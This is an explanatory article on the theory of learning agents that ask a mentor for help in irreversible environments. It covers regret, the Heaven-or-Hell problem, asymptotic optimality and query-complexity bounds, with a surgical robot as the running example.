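# Self-sufficiency in learning agents: high reward without resets in an unknown, unbounded environment

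## What it means for an agent to become self-sufficient

A learning agent is a program that takes one action after another and uses what it observes to act better later. Theorists have proved a great deal about how fast such agents can learn, but nearly all of their proofs assume that no single mistake does too much harm. The agent can try everything and see what works, because either the effects of its mistakes fade or somebody resets it to the start. Research on self-sufficient agents drops that assumption. The agent acts in an unknown world that nobody can reset, and it may ask a mentor for help. Researchers study whether it can come to earn about as much reward as the mentor would, while asking for help in an ever smaller share of its steps.

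One example is a surgical robot that works beside a human surgeon. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, mention surgical robots among the machines that nobody wants learning by trying all possible behaviours. In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University presented an early version, SRT-H, which learned from videos of operations. It completed all 17 actions of one phase of a gallbladder removal in each of eight trials on animal tissue outside a living body, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο*, a Greek HuffPost article on autonomous surgery. It also took spoken commands from the team, which the trade publication The Robot Report compares to a novice surgeon working with a mentor.

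Eight successes in eight trials are still compatible with a failure rate of around 30 percent, and a mistake in dead tissue harms nobody. On living patients, the robot would eventually meet a situation that its training did not cover, and some wrong cuts would be irreversible. It could ask the surgeon at every step, but then she might as well operate herself. Can it learn to ask less and less often and still do about as well as she would? *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general answer so far, and the terms below follow its usage.

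### States, rewards and regret

At each step the agent observes a state, a list of numbers that describes its situation, such as 12 millimetres between the blade and the nearest artery and a contact force of 0.3 newtons. It picks an action from a finite list (cut, clip, hold still, withdraw), and the world moves to the next state. A reward between 0 and 1 measures how good the action was in that state. A clean cut might get 0.9 and a cut into the wrong tissue 0.1. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "hold still if the artery is nearer than 5 millimetres, otherwise cut". Replacing the 5 with another number gives a different policy, and all the rules of this form make up a policy class.

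A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If the robot clips a bleeding vessel, the next state might be "dry" with probability 0.95 and "still bleeding" with probability 0.05, whether the bleeding began a second ago or ten minutes ago. If the duration of the bleeding matters, the modeller has to include it in the state. The 2026 proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state. This is a strong assumption in surgery, where a bleed hidden from the cameras behind an organ still affects what happens next.

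The horizon, T, is the number of steps over which one judges the agent. Regret compares two separate runs of that length from the same starting conditions, one with the mentor in charge and one with the agent:

regret = (mentor's expected total reward over T steps) − (agent's expected total reward over T steps)

If the surgeon would collect 9,000 over 10,000 steps and the robot collects 8,800, the regret is 200, or 0.02 per step.

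Because regret here compares two separate runs, it includes the lasting loss from a mistake. Suppose the robot severs an artery at step 10 and earns nothing from then on, while the surgeon in her own run would have gone on earning 0.9 a step. The robot's regret is then about 9,000. The usual measure in online learning, the study of agents whose performance counts while they learn, would leave out nearly all of this loss. As Plaut and colleagues note in the 2024 paper, that measure compares the agent with the best policy on the same sequence of inputs. From step 11 onwards, the best policy would also face a severed artery and earn nothing.

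A quantity is in O(T) if it stays below some fixed multiple of the horizon T, and in o(T), or sublinear, if its ratio to T tends to zero as T grows. Losing one point of reward every ten steps adds up to T/10, which is in O(T) but not in o(T), because the ratio stays at a tenth. The square root of T is in o(T), since it is 100 for T = 10,000 (a ratio of 1 percent) and 10,000 for T = 100,000,000 (0.01 percent). An algorithm whose regret is in o(T) is called "no-regret", although its total regret may still grow without bound as long as the average per step tends to zero.

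### What happens when the agent asks

The mentor has a fixed policy. When the agent queries her, she shows the action her policy assigns to the current state, and the agent takes it. She doesn't give reasons, rank the alternatives or say what she would do in other states. The agent alone decides when to query her, and she never intervenes unasked.

In the 2024 model, asking is just another action the agent can choose, and it yields the same payoff as the mentor's action. The 2026 algorithm adds a second kind of query. Occasionally, at random, the agent asks in a state it already counts as familiar, takes its own action anyway, and uses the mentor's answer only to improve later choices.

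These answers are the agent's only feedback, because in both models it never sees its rewards. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues give a practical reason. The payoff of a step is the probability of getting through it without catastrophe, meaning an error that cannot be repaired, and in real life one sees only whether the catastrophe happened. A surgeon whose patient survives does not learn whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million. In textbook MDPs the agent does see its rewards, but the 2026 algorithm does not use them, so the 2026 paper drops that assumption, which makes its theorem slightly stronger.

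### The definition and what it lets through

Let Q(T) be the expected number of steps, out of T, at which the agent queries the mentor. The agent is self-sufficient if Q(T) is in o(T), meaning that the expected share of steps with a query approaches zero as T grows.

Three patterns of asking show how the definition sorts agents:

| Horizon T | One step in ten | T to the power 3/4 | Exactly 500 questions |
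|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 500 (5%) |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | about 31,600 (3.2%) | 500 (0.05%) |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 (10%) | 1,000,000 (1%) | 500 (0.0005%) |

The agent that stops after 500 questions is self-sufficient, and the one that asks at one step in ten is not. The agent in the middle column, which asks 1,000 times in 10,000 steps and a million times in 100 million steps, is becoming self-sufficient if its rate of asking keeps falling toward zero, even though its total number of questions grows without limit. Its total over T steps is T to the power 3/4, which is also, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate in the final theorem of 2026 for a world where a single number describes the state. If a step lasts one second, the longer run takes a little over three years, and the surgeon hears a question every 100 seconds on average. Few people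 would call that robot self-sufficient in the everyday sense. An agent whose rate fell to one percent and then stayed there would fail the test, but a finite record of questions isn't enough to distinguish it from an agent whose rate keeps falling.

T is the length of the whole run, so the rows of the table describe different runs, and the designer may tune the agent differently for each. The definition does not require the agent to ask less often as a run goes on. The 2026 algorithm makes its random queries at the same rate throughout a run. The lay summary of *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* describes the system as gradually becoming self-sufficient, which suggests a single robot that asks less over time. A standard technique mostly produces this behavior. The agent plans for 1,000 steps, then for 2,000, then for 4,000 and so on, choosing its settings afresh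 each time, so each stretch has a lower rate of questions than the one before.

Q(T) is also an average over possible runs, so an agent that never asks in nine runs out of ten and asks at every step in the tenth has the same Q(10,000) as one that asks 1,000 times in every run. The 2024 definition requires a single sublinear bound to hold for every payoff function and every mentor policy that the model allows, so an agent that stops asking only under an easy mentor does not meet it.

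A robot that cuts at random and never asks for help is fully self-sufficient, because its query count of zero is in o(T). A robot that asks at every step and copies the answer has no regret, but it makes Q(T) = T queries. Each half of the goal is trivial alone, and the difficulty lies in keeping both the regret and the number of queries sublinear. The two could be combined into a single score with a penalty for each query, but the 2026 paper keeps them separate because it is unclear how large the penalty should be.

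Self-sufficiency does not show that the agent is right. It measures how often the agent asks for help, and an agent can stop asking because it has learned or because it mistakes a new situation for a familiar one. Self-sufficiency also differs from permission to act alone, which other people grant. A hospital could let a robot operate unattended while it still has a question at every tenth step, or could keep a surgeon in the room with a robot that has had no questions for a year. The theoretical guarantee requires someone to be at least on call, because it assumes that the agent can get an answer at any step where it asks, and nobody can predict which steps those will be.

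### High reward, without resets, in an unknown and unbounded world

"High reward" means reward close to the mentor's, and neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper assumes that the mentor is optimal. If the best possible policy would earn 0.9 per step and the surgeon earns 0.6, the theorem guarantees only that the robot's average reward will approach 0.6.

A reset returns the agent to a starting state and so undoes its mistakes. According to Plaut and colleagues, theorists who let actions have lasting effects have mostly assumed either that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh at the beginning of each "episode". A surgical simulator satisfies the second assumption, but an operating theatre does not, because a new patient gives the robot another operation without repairing any harm done in the last one. The 2024 paper argues that training only in a simulator is not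 enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the world that the laboratory did not contain.

"Unknown" means that the agent starts without knowing how the world responds to its actions or which actions earn reward. It has no prior (a list of possible worlds with a probability for each), which much earlier work on asking for help relied on. Unlike agents in some related work on learning under safety constraints, it also does not start with a policy that it knows to be safe. But it does know the policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and it can tell how far its current state is from states in which it has asked for help. These are both substantial assumptions, and the second may be harder to meet in practice.

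"Unbounded" refers to the set of states, which may be infinite, so the agent may never see the same state twice. The distance from blade to artery might be 12.0 millimetres today and 12.03 tomorrow. A robot that only looked up the surgeon's past answers in a table would never find an entry for the exact state it was in, so it has to apply answers from similar states. The total number of questions may also have to keep growing, because the agent can keep reaching regions it hasn't asked about. However, the 2026 bound on the number of queries includes the expected spread of the states that the agent visits, raised to the power of the number of dimensions. With three numbers per state, doubling the spread makes that term eight times as large, so if the agent kept drifting farther away, the bound could stop being sublinear.

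### How the question arose

The 2024 paper, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, dealt only with catastrophe. The agent's task is to maximize the product of its payoffs, which equals its chance of getting through the whole run without catastrophe. Small risks compound over many steps. A robot with a 99.9 percent chance of getting through each step has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 of them. The researchers therefore required the total regret, not just the average, to tend to zero, and they found conditions under which an agent can achieve this while its rate of queries also tends to zero.

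That left out reward. A surgical robot that never picks up the scalpel may avoid every catastrophe, but it is useless. It remained unclear whether an agent could avoid irreparable errors, earn high reward and still become self-sufficient. A first proof that it could appeared in February 2025, a few months before Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) published the catastrophe paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the generalized proof in 2026. That proof uses three reductions, each a recipe for turning any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for another, so it covers a family of algorithms, where a direct proof would cover only one.

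Plaut and colleagues write that their result "may be the first formal proof" that an agent can earn high reward while needing its mentor less and less often, in an unknown, unbounded world where nobody can undo a costly mistake. The claim covers this whole combination of conditions and would be much weaker if any of them were dropped. No-regret algorithms have existed for years for settings with resets or with mistakes that wear off. Earlier agents that asked for help mostly relied on a prior that contained the true world or something near it, which is realistic only when the possible worlds are few or simple. Of the earlier work that the 2024 paper mentions, the nearest attempt without a prior is by Maillard and colleagues (2019), whose agent asks for demonstrations that start from its present state. In the worst case, both its regret and the number of demonstrations grow in proportion to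 T, so the agent never becomes self-sufficient.

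## Why trial and error gives no guarantee when mistakes are permanent

An agent with nobody to ask can learn what an action does only by taking it. So if some actions cannot be undone, no algorithm can guarantee high reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025) illustrate this in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell".

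### The Heaven or Hell problem

Suppose an agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to Heaven, where every step earns a reward of 1, and the other to Hell, where every step earns 0. The agent cannot leave either, and the first step itself earns nothing. There are two possible worlds. In World A, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell, and in World B the destinations are swapped. The starting state looks the same in both worlds. A surgical robot would face this problem if it had to cut one of two ducts that look alike on its camera, and cutting the wrong one would kill the patient.

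Without a mentor, regret compares the agent with the best policy for the world it is in, and that policy collects T − 1. Let p be the probability that the agent picks action 1. At that moment it has seen nothing that differs between the worlds, so p is the same in both, and the expected regrets are:

World A: (1 − p)(T − 1)

World B: p(T − 1)

The two regrets add up to T − 1 whatever p is, so in at least one world the agent's regret is (T − 1)/2 or more, which is linear in T. For T = 10,000, an agent that always picks action 1 has a regret of zero in World A and 9,999 in World B. An agent that tosses a coin has a regret of 4,999.5 in each. Later learning does not help, because the agent finds out which action was right only after losing the chance to take it.

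Letting the agent wait does not help. Suppose a third action keeps the agent at the start and earns 0.5 per step. The agent learns nothing by waiting, so whenever it finally chooses, its chance of reaching Heaven in one world still equals its chance of reaching Hell in the other. Averaged over the two worlds, each step after the choice earns 0.5, the same as waiting. The agent's average total therefore never exceeds T/2, while the best policy still collects T − 1.

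Knowing how likely each world is doesn't make the expected regret sublinear either. If World A were nine times as likely as World B, picking action 1 would be sensible, but the expected regret would still be a tenth of T − 1. The argument only rules out a guarantee that covers both worlds, so the agent may still choose correctly by luck. Any theorem that guarantees sublinear regret must therefore exclude such pairs of worlds, assume the agent has more information, or change how the agent is scored.

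### Assuming that errors can be repaired

The simplest assumption is that the agent is reset. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) divides the agent's run into episodes of H steps, each with a fresh starting state. If the starting state is always the one with the two doors, an agent that lands in Hell loses one episode and takes the other action from then on, so its regret is at most H − 1 however long it runs.

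For each action in each state, their algorithm estimates how much reward will follow and adds a bonus, which is large if the agent has rarely tried the action. An untried action starts with a value of H, the most the agent could earn in an episode. The agent always takes the action with the highest total, so it tries everything that might still turn out to be good. This strategy is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". With S states and A actions, the regret after T steps grows roughly as the square root of HSAT, once T is at least H³S³A (and SA is at least H). For 10 states, 4 actions and episodes of 20 steps, that threshold is 32 million steps. The formula then gives a regret of 160,000, or 0.005 per step, leaving out some large constants and logarithms. In a world without resets, the same optimism would lead the agent into any trap it had not yet seen.

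Other theorists do without resets but assume the world is communicating, meaning the agent can get from every state to every other. A mistake then wastes only the time it takes to come back. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure that time by the diameter D. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and D is the largest such average over all pairs of states. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their algorithm's regret is at most D × S × √(AT). They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least the order of √(DSAT) in some such world.

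With 10 states, 4 actions and 100 million steps, a diameter D of 20 gives an upper bound on regret of 4 million, or 4 percent of the most the agent could lose. A diameter of 1,000 gives 200 million, which is more than the agent could lose, so the bound is uninformative. If Heaven and Hell had exits that took about D steps to find, regret would be sublinear in the number of steps T for any fixed D. But if D is a fixed fraction of T, the lower bound grows in proportion to T and the upper bound grows faster, and if there is no exit, D is infinite. Whether an error is recoverable therefore depends on the horizon. Damage that takes 1,000 steps to repair hardly matters in a run of a million steps, but it ruins a run of 500 steps.

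Recent work has made the regret theory more precise but still assumes that the MDP is communicating. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) established how little regret a reasonable algorithm can have in a given communicating MDP over a long run, which had been an open question for decades. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) then gave an algorithm that attains this minimum. Its regret grows only as the logarithm of T times a constant that depends on the MDP.

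### Regret in multichain MDPs

The Heaven or Hell problem is a multichain MDP, the general kind, in which the agent may end up in one of several regions that it can never leave. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) distinguishes reaching the best of these regions from doing well inside it. An algorithm that is given the whole MDP can work out how to do both, but a learner has to choose a region before it has seen any of them.

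*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) presents an algorithm with sublinear regret for "any finite" MDP, but the paper assumes that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. Heaven or Hell violates that assumption at the first step. The paper addresses a different problem, which is states that the agent cannot reach. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a hole in its middle is a valid picture, but it never arises from an intact wall. An optimistic algorithm may keep trying to reach such states forever. The paper's algorithm starts to treat a transition as impossible once the agent has tried the action often enough without seeing it.

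*Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025) bounds regret in unichain MDPs, where each policy has only one region in which it can settle. These MDPs can include states that the agent leaves and never revisits. But they rule out a choice between Heaven and Hell, because if there is a state the agent can never leave, every policy ends up there, and the agent's choices don't affect its long-run average reward.

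Two papers from 2026 allow permanent mistakes, but neither proves a regret bound. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) is meant for cases like a robot that goes down a steep slope and cannot climb back. Its algorithm starts with a map that shows which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are or how much reward they give. It divides the map into regions in which the agent can move freely, learns how much reward each region yields, and then works out whether to stay in a region or leave it. Its estimates converge with probability 1 to the best achievable average reward. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the map would show two doors and two rooms without exits, and the algorithm would need data from both rooms to learn which one gives reward. Yu and Heidt note that a single trajectory may not provide such data, so it may have to come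 from a simulator or from several trajectories, which amount to resets for a robot that has only one life.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) studies methods that improve a policy in small steps. These methods search only among policies that give every action a positive probability, and Lee and Ryu prove that one of them comes close to the best such policy. This guarantee can be very weak when there is a trap nearby. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step as long as it stays where it is, and a second action takes it to Hell. The best policy never takes the second action and averages 1 per step. Every policy in the search takes that action with some positive probability at each step, so it eventually ends in Hell and its long-run average is 0. A policy that goes straight to Hell is therefore as good as any other in the search.

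### Judging the agent only from where it stands

One can also keep the traps and change the score. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, compare the agent at each moment with the best that anyone could do from its present situation:

gap = (best achievable value from here) − (agent's value from here)

The value is a weighted average of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best achievable value tends to zero in every world of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average of that gap over time tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter apply these definitions to all deterministic worlds that a computer program could generate, a far more general class than finite MDPs.

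In Hell, the best achievable value and the agent's value are both 0, so the gap between them stays at 0. The agent that picks action 1 in World B therefore immediately meets the definition of optimality there, even in its strong form. Lattimore and Hutter point this out and regard it as a seemingly unavoidable consequence of learning in a world where the agent cannot always go back.

Some regret bounds for MDPs have the same feature. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) defines regret as the sum of such gaps over the states that the agent itself visits. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, Heaven is worth 9 to an agent at the start. An agent that walks into Hell has a gap of 9 at the first step and zero at every later one. Its regret by this measure is 9 for any T, though over 10,000 steps it has missed 9,999 points of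 reward. The paper notes that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and cannot restart.

Even this lenient standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all the worlds they consider, for any computable discounting. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later presented an agent called Inq that meets the standard if it looks only a limited distance ahead. Inq explores at random times, and more often when it expects to learn more.

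### What happens to agents that try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that an agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1 if two premises hold. First, the agent is asymptotically optimal in every world that a computer program could generate, including worlds with chance events. Second, under what they call the No Heaven Assumption, the agent has no way of getting near-maximal reward forever in the actual world. The same result holds for the asymptotically optimal agents they knew of, even without the second premise.

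The proof considers an action the agent might try, such as jumping off a roof, in a situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent jumps n times, survives, and never jumps again. Now imagine a twin world that is identical until the next jump, after which it gives maximal reward forever. A program could generate the twin too, so the agent must also be asymptotically optimal there. But because the agent never makes that jump, it sees and does the same things in both worlds. In the twin, it keeps getting less than the maximum reward when one more jump would bring the maximum, so the gap does not tend to zero. This contradicts the premise that the agent is asymptotically optimal, so it must keep jumping forever. If each jump has at least a 1 percent chance of killing it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is at most about 0.7 percent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

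One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, so he could not rule out that he was missing something wonderful. An asymptotically optimal agent has to find the answers to such questions.

The word "incapacitated" is broad, however. In the strong version of the theorem, it means that after some point, no recognizable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could destroy itself with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent that cannot even destroy itself has lost much of its power. But a robot behind a railing it cannot climb fits the definition as well as a robot without legs, and many people would be happy with the railing. "With probability 1" also refers to an infinite run, so the destruction could come after a day or after a billion years. Still, the theorem strengthens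 the case against trial and error in one respect, because even a weaker goal than sublinear regret leads to destruction or incapacitation. Sublinear regret requires the agent to do about as well as was possible from the beginning, while asymptotic optimality requires only that it eventually do as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up.

The conclusion does not follow for agents with a different aim. Cohen and colleagues mention AIXI, an idealized agent that starts with a probability for every computable world and maximizes its expected reward. It isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring. In their simplified example, one action always pays 0.5. The other pays 0 up to some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent initially assigns a probability of one half to that time never coming. Trying the uncertain action once at the start is worthwhile because it raises the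 expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never pay rises to about 99 percent. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts to pay at step 150.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent like this, because the agent accepts that it may miss something good. But its first experiments may still be fatal. How much it risks depends on the probabilities it started with, and therefore on what it or its designers knew before it began to act.

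### Starting with knowledge of what is safe

In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent that knows action 1 is safe has nothing left to learn. Research on constrained MDPs uses this kind of knowledge in less trivial worlds. A constrained MDP has costs as well as rewards, and the agent must collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected cost below a limit. For the surgical robot, finished operations might count as reward and lost blood as cost.

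According to Plaut and colleagues, some of this work assumes that the agent knows the exact safety constraint and so can tell in advance which actions cause catastrophe. Other work, including papers by Liu and colleagues (2021) and Stradi and colleagues (2024), assumes that the agent knows one fully safe policy and also gets periodic resets. The agent can follow the safe policy while it collects data, then depart from it only where even a pessimistic estimate of the cost, based on that data, stays below the limit.

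But somebody has to supply the safe policy, and it has to be safe in every state the agent may reach. For a surgical robot, holding still is safe only until the patient starts to bleed. A limit on the expected cost is also a weak safeguard, because the average can stay low while a few runs go terribly wrong. If a death counts as a cost of 1,000 and the limit is 1 per operation, a policy that kills one patient in 1,000 satisfies the constraint.

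A cost constraint does not remove the need for errors to be recoverable either. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves regret bounds for constrained worlds that are communicating except for some states that every policy eventually leaves for good. According to the paper, even a central step of the theory appears harder to extend to multichain worlds, because the argument uses a policy that settles in a single region, and a multichain world may not have a suitable one.

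### Recoverable errors and training in simulation

One objection is that this matters little in practice, because most real errors are recoverable and the dangerous part of learning can take place in a simulator, which can be reset after any mistake. The robot could cut the wrong duct ten thousand times there and enter the operating theatre only after it had stopped making that mistake. Plaut and colleagues partly agree, writing that algorithms which try all possible behaviors may be suitable mainly for simulation, where the rewards are not real.

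The reply also has a point about the proof. Heaven or Hell depends on two actions that look exactly alike, and actions in the real world seldom do. A cliff looks different from a path, but the difference helps only an agent that already connects the look of a cliff with falling. That agent must have learned the connection earlier or received it from its designers, so it has prior knowledge that the Heaven or Hell agent lacks.

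A simulator can supply such knowledge, but only about situations it contains. It solves the problem of the two ducts if its designers included that choice and got the consequences right. Otherwise, more time in the simulator doesn't help. If they left out some rare anatomy, the robot first faces the choice on a living patient, having learned nothing about it. If they got the consequences wrong, the robot does worse than one that knows nothing about the choice, because it has learned to pick Hell.

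How much this matters depends on how long the agent runs. Suppose that one step in 1,000 brings a situation that the simulator lacked, that one in 100 of these situations involves an irreversible choice, and that the robot then chooses wrongly half the time. These numbers are invented, but not especially pessimistic. The risk of a permanent mistake is then 5 in a million per step. Over 10,000 steps the robot has a 95 percent chance of avoiding one, and most people would consider the simulator adequate. Over a million steps the chance is below 1 percent. Trial and error cannot reduce the risk, because the robot would need to make at least one permanent mistake to learn from. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the agent ask somebody who already knows.

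## Why a mentor alone is not enough

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent needs to ask its mentor only one question. It asks before its first step, and she shows it the action that leads to Heaven. Most problems contain more choices of this kind, and the agent has to work out which ones it can already make by itself.

### Asking when the remaining policies disagree

Suppose the surgeon follows one of 1,000 known policies and the robot does not know which. In each state, the robot works out what every remaining policy would do. If they all agree, it takes that action without asking. If they disagree, it asks the surgeon and discards every policy that would have acted differently. Each question removes at least one policy, so the robot asks at most 999 times, however long it runs. It never discards the surgeon's own policy, so its actions always match hers.

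*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes this method as part of a framework in which a learner may say "I don't know" but must never give a wrong answer. In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten patrons could fill these two roles in 90 ways, so the owner has to say "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorized the outcome for each group of patrons might have to say it 1,024 times.

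The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one an adversary picks. This matters because an agent's actions influence which states come next. But the method works only if the mentor's policy is on the list, which *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019) notes is a strong assumption. If the surgeon follows some other policy, the remaining policies may all agree on an action she would never take, and the robot then makes the mistake without asking.

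Asking on disagreement can also work for infinitely many policies. Let the state be a single number between 0 and 1, and suppose the surgeon holds still below some threshold and cuts above it. The robot knows that the threshold lies between the highest state seen so far where she would hold still and the lowest where she would cut, and it asks only when a new state falls into this gap. If the states are independent and uniformly distributed, the robot asks at step t only if the newest of the t states is closer to the threshold than all the others on its side. At most two of the t states are the closest on their side, and each state is equally likely to be the newest, so the chance of a question is at most 2/t. These chances add up to fewer than 30 questions on average in a million steps, and at most about 42 in a billion.

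*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) credits Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) with the underlying principle of never asking for an answer one can deduce. The number of questions needed depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks, which theorists measure with the "disagreement coefficient". For each r, they consider all policies that differ from the mentor's in at most a share r of the states, and divide the share of states in which any of these policies disagree by r. The coefficient is the largest such ratio. Thresholds within r of the surgeon's disagree on a stretch of length 2r, so their coefficient is 2.

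### A tiny interval anywhere

Now suppose the surgeon cuts everywhere except in one interval, where she withdraws. The interval may be tiny and lie anywhere, like a rare anatomical variant nobody has described to the robot. Even after a million answers of "cut", any state the robot has not asked about could be in the interval. Policies that each differ from the surgeon's in only a small share of states can therefore, between them, disagree with hers in every state, and the ratio grows without limit as r shrinks. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a coefficient of 2 for thresholds and infinity for intervals. A robot that asks whenever policies disagree will ask at every step until it hits the interval.

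*Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, studies a finite version in which the correct answer is "yes" in exactly one state and "no" in all others. With about a million states, a learner that may never be wrong can need about a million questions. A learner that may be wrong once needs no questions, because it can answer "no" until it makes a mistake, which reveals the "yes" state. Li and colleagues mention a similar gap for rules that apply only when several signs are all present. With 40 possible signs, a learner that guesses makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that may not err can need on the order of a million questions.

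Sayedi and colleagues compare this trade-off to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. With one egg, you have to try the floors one by one from the bottom. With two eggs and 100 floors, about 14 drops are enough. Similarly, for a class of a million policies, allowing one mistake reduces the worst-case number of questions from 999,999 to about 1,414. A robot can't take advantage of this reduction if a mistake would kill the patient.

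Even thresholds are hard to learn when the states are not random. Suppose the robot lowers its blade toward an artery by a tenth of a millimetre at a time, so that every new distance is smaller than all the earlier ones. At each step, the thresholds that fit the surgeon's earlier answers still give different actions, so the robot keeps asking until the surgeon first tells it to hold still. As Sayedi and colleagues note, thresholds are as hard in the worst case as any other finite class of the same size.

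So an agent that must always match its mentor may never become self-sufficient. To ask less often, it has to act in some states without being sure what the mentor would do, which is safe only if the resulting errors are rare or minor.

### Local generalization

Plaut and colleagues limit the cost of errors by assuming that an answer from one state is nearly as good in a similar state. They call this local generalization. For any two states s and s′, the assumption is:

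|payoff in s of the mentor's action for s − payoff in s of the mentor's action for s′| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′)

Here L is a constant, and the payoff is again the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. In their example, if a doctor says a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is safe to ignore, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe to ignore too. If L were 0.05 per millimetre, reusing the doctor's answer would raise the risk by at most 0.005.

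The assumption makes tiny intervals much less dangerous. If the surgeon withdraws only in an interval of width 0.001, every state inside it is at most 0.0005 from a state where she cuts. Cutting inside the interval can therefore lose at most 0.0005 × L, so one such mistake does little harm even though the interval may still be anywhere.

Local generalization follows from a more standard assumption, Lipschitz continuity, if the mentor is optimal. Lipschitz continuity means that the payoff of each action changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose the robot is in state s and copies the surgeon's action from s′, at distance d. The copied action's payoff is at most L × d lower in s than in s′. In s′, its payoff is at least as high as that of the action she would choose in s, because she is optimal. The payoff of the action she would choose in s is at most L × d lower in s′ than in s. So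 in s, the copied action's payoff is at most 2L × d lower than that of the action she would choose there.

The argument fails if the mentor makes mistakes. If a surgeon acts well at 12 mm from the artery but carelessly at 12.1 mm, an agent that applies the 12.1 mm answer at 12 mm may do just as badly. Local generalization therefore requires a consistent mentor as well as smoothly changing risks.

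### When the mentor may follow any policy

Small errors can still add up. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, the worst-case regret of any agent that asks the mentor a sublinear number of questions grows without bound (Theorem 4.1). This holds even if the states are drawn independently and uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, the payoffs never change over time, and local generalization is true.

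To construct such a world, they cut the line into f equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right throughout that section. The right action has a payoff of 1, so a mentor who always picks it never causes a catastrophe. The wrong action also has a payoff of 1 at the section's borders, but its payoff falls with slope L to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle. This is the most harm that local generalization allows. Because both actions are harmless at the borders, each section can have its own right action without violating the assumption.

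The agent learns nothing about the coins for other sections by asking in one. Where it has not asked, it can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time, and each error adds L/(4f) to the loss on average, where f is the number of sections. If f were T, about T/2 errors would add L/(4T) each, for a total of L/8, which does not grow with T. If f were only Q, the number of questions, the agent could ask in every section. Plaut and colleagues therefore set f to about √(QT). Most sections then never get a question, and the total loss is about LT/(8f) = (L/8) × √(T/Q). If Q is sublinear in T, T/Q grows without limit, and so does the loss.

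For L = 1, this estimate gives the following results:

| Steps | Questions | Sections | Total loss | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 (1%) | 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 100 million | 100,000 (0.1%) | 3.2 million | 3.95 | 2% |
| 10 billion | 1 million (0.01%) | 100 million | 12.5 | 0.0004% |

Each point here is a probability of survival, so an agent that loses 12.5 points in 10 billion steps almost certainly causes a catastrophe along the way. The same loss would be a very good result if the points were ordinary reward. Plaut and colleagues state as a corollary that, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe, the chance that an agent that asks sublinearly many questions avoids one tends to zero in the worst case.

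The formal proof is more cautious and counts only steps in the middle half of a section, where each error adds at least L/(4f) to the loss. With high probability, the agent's more frequent action is wrong in at least about a quarter of the sections without questions, and those sections contain at least half the expected number of such steps. The loss is then at least LT/(256f), which is 32 times smaller than the estimate but grows at the same rate. This bound applies to the average loss over all sequences of coin tosses, so at least one sequence must give a loss that large, and that sequence is the worst case in the theorem.

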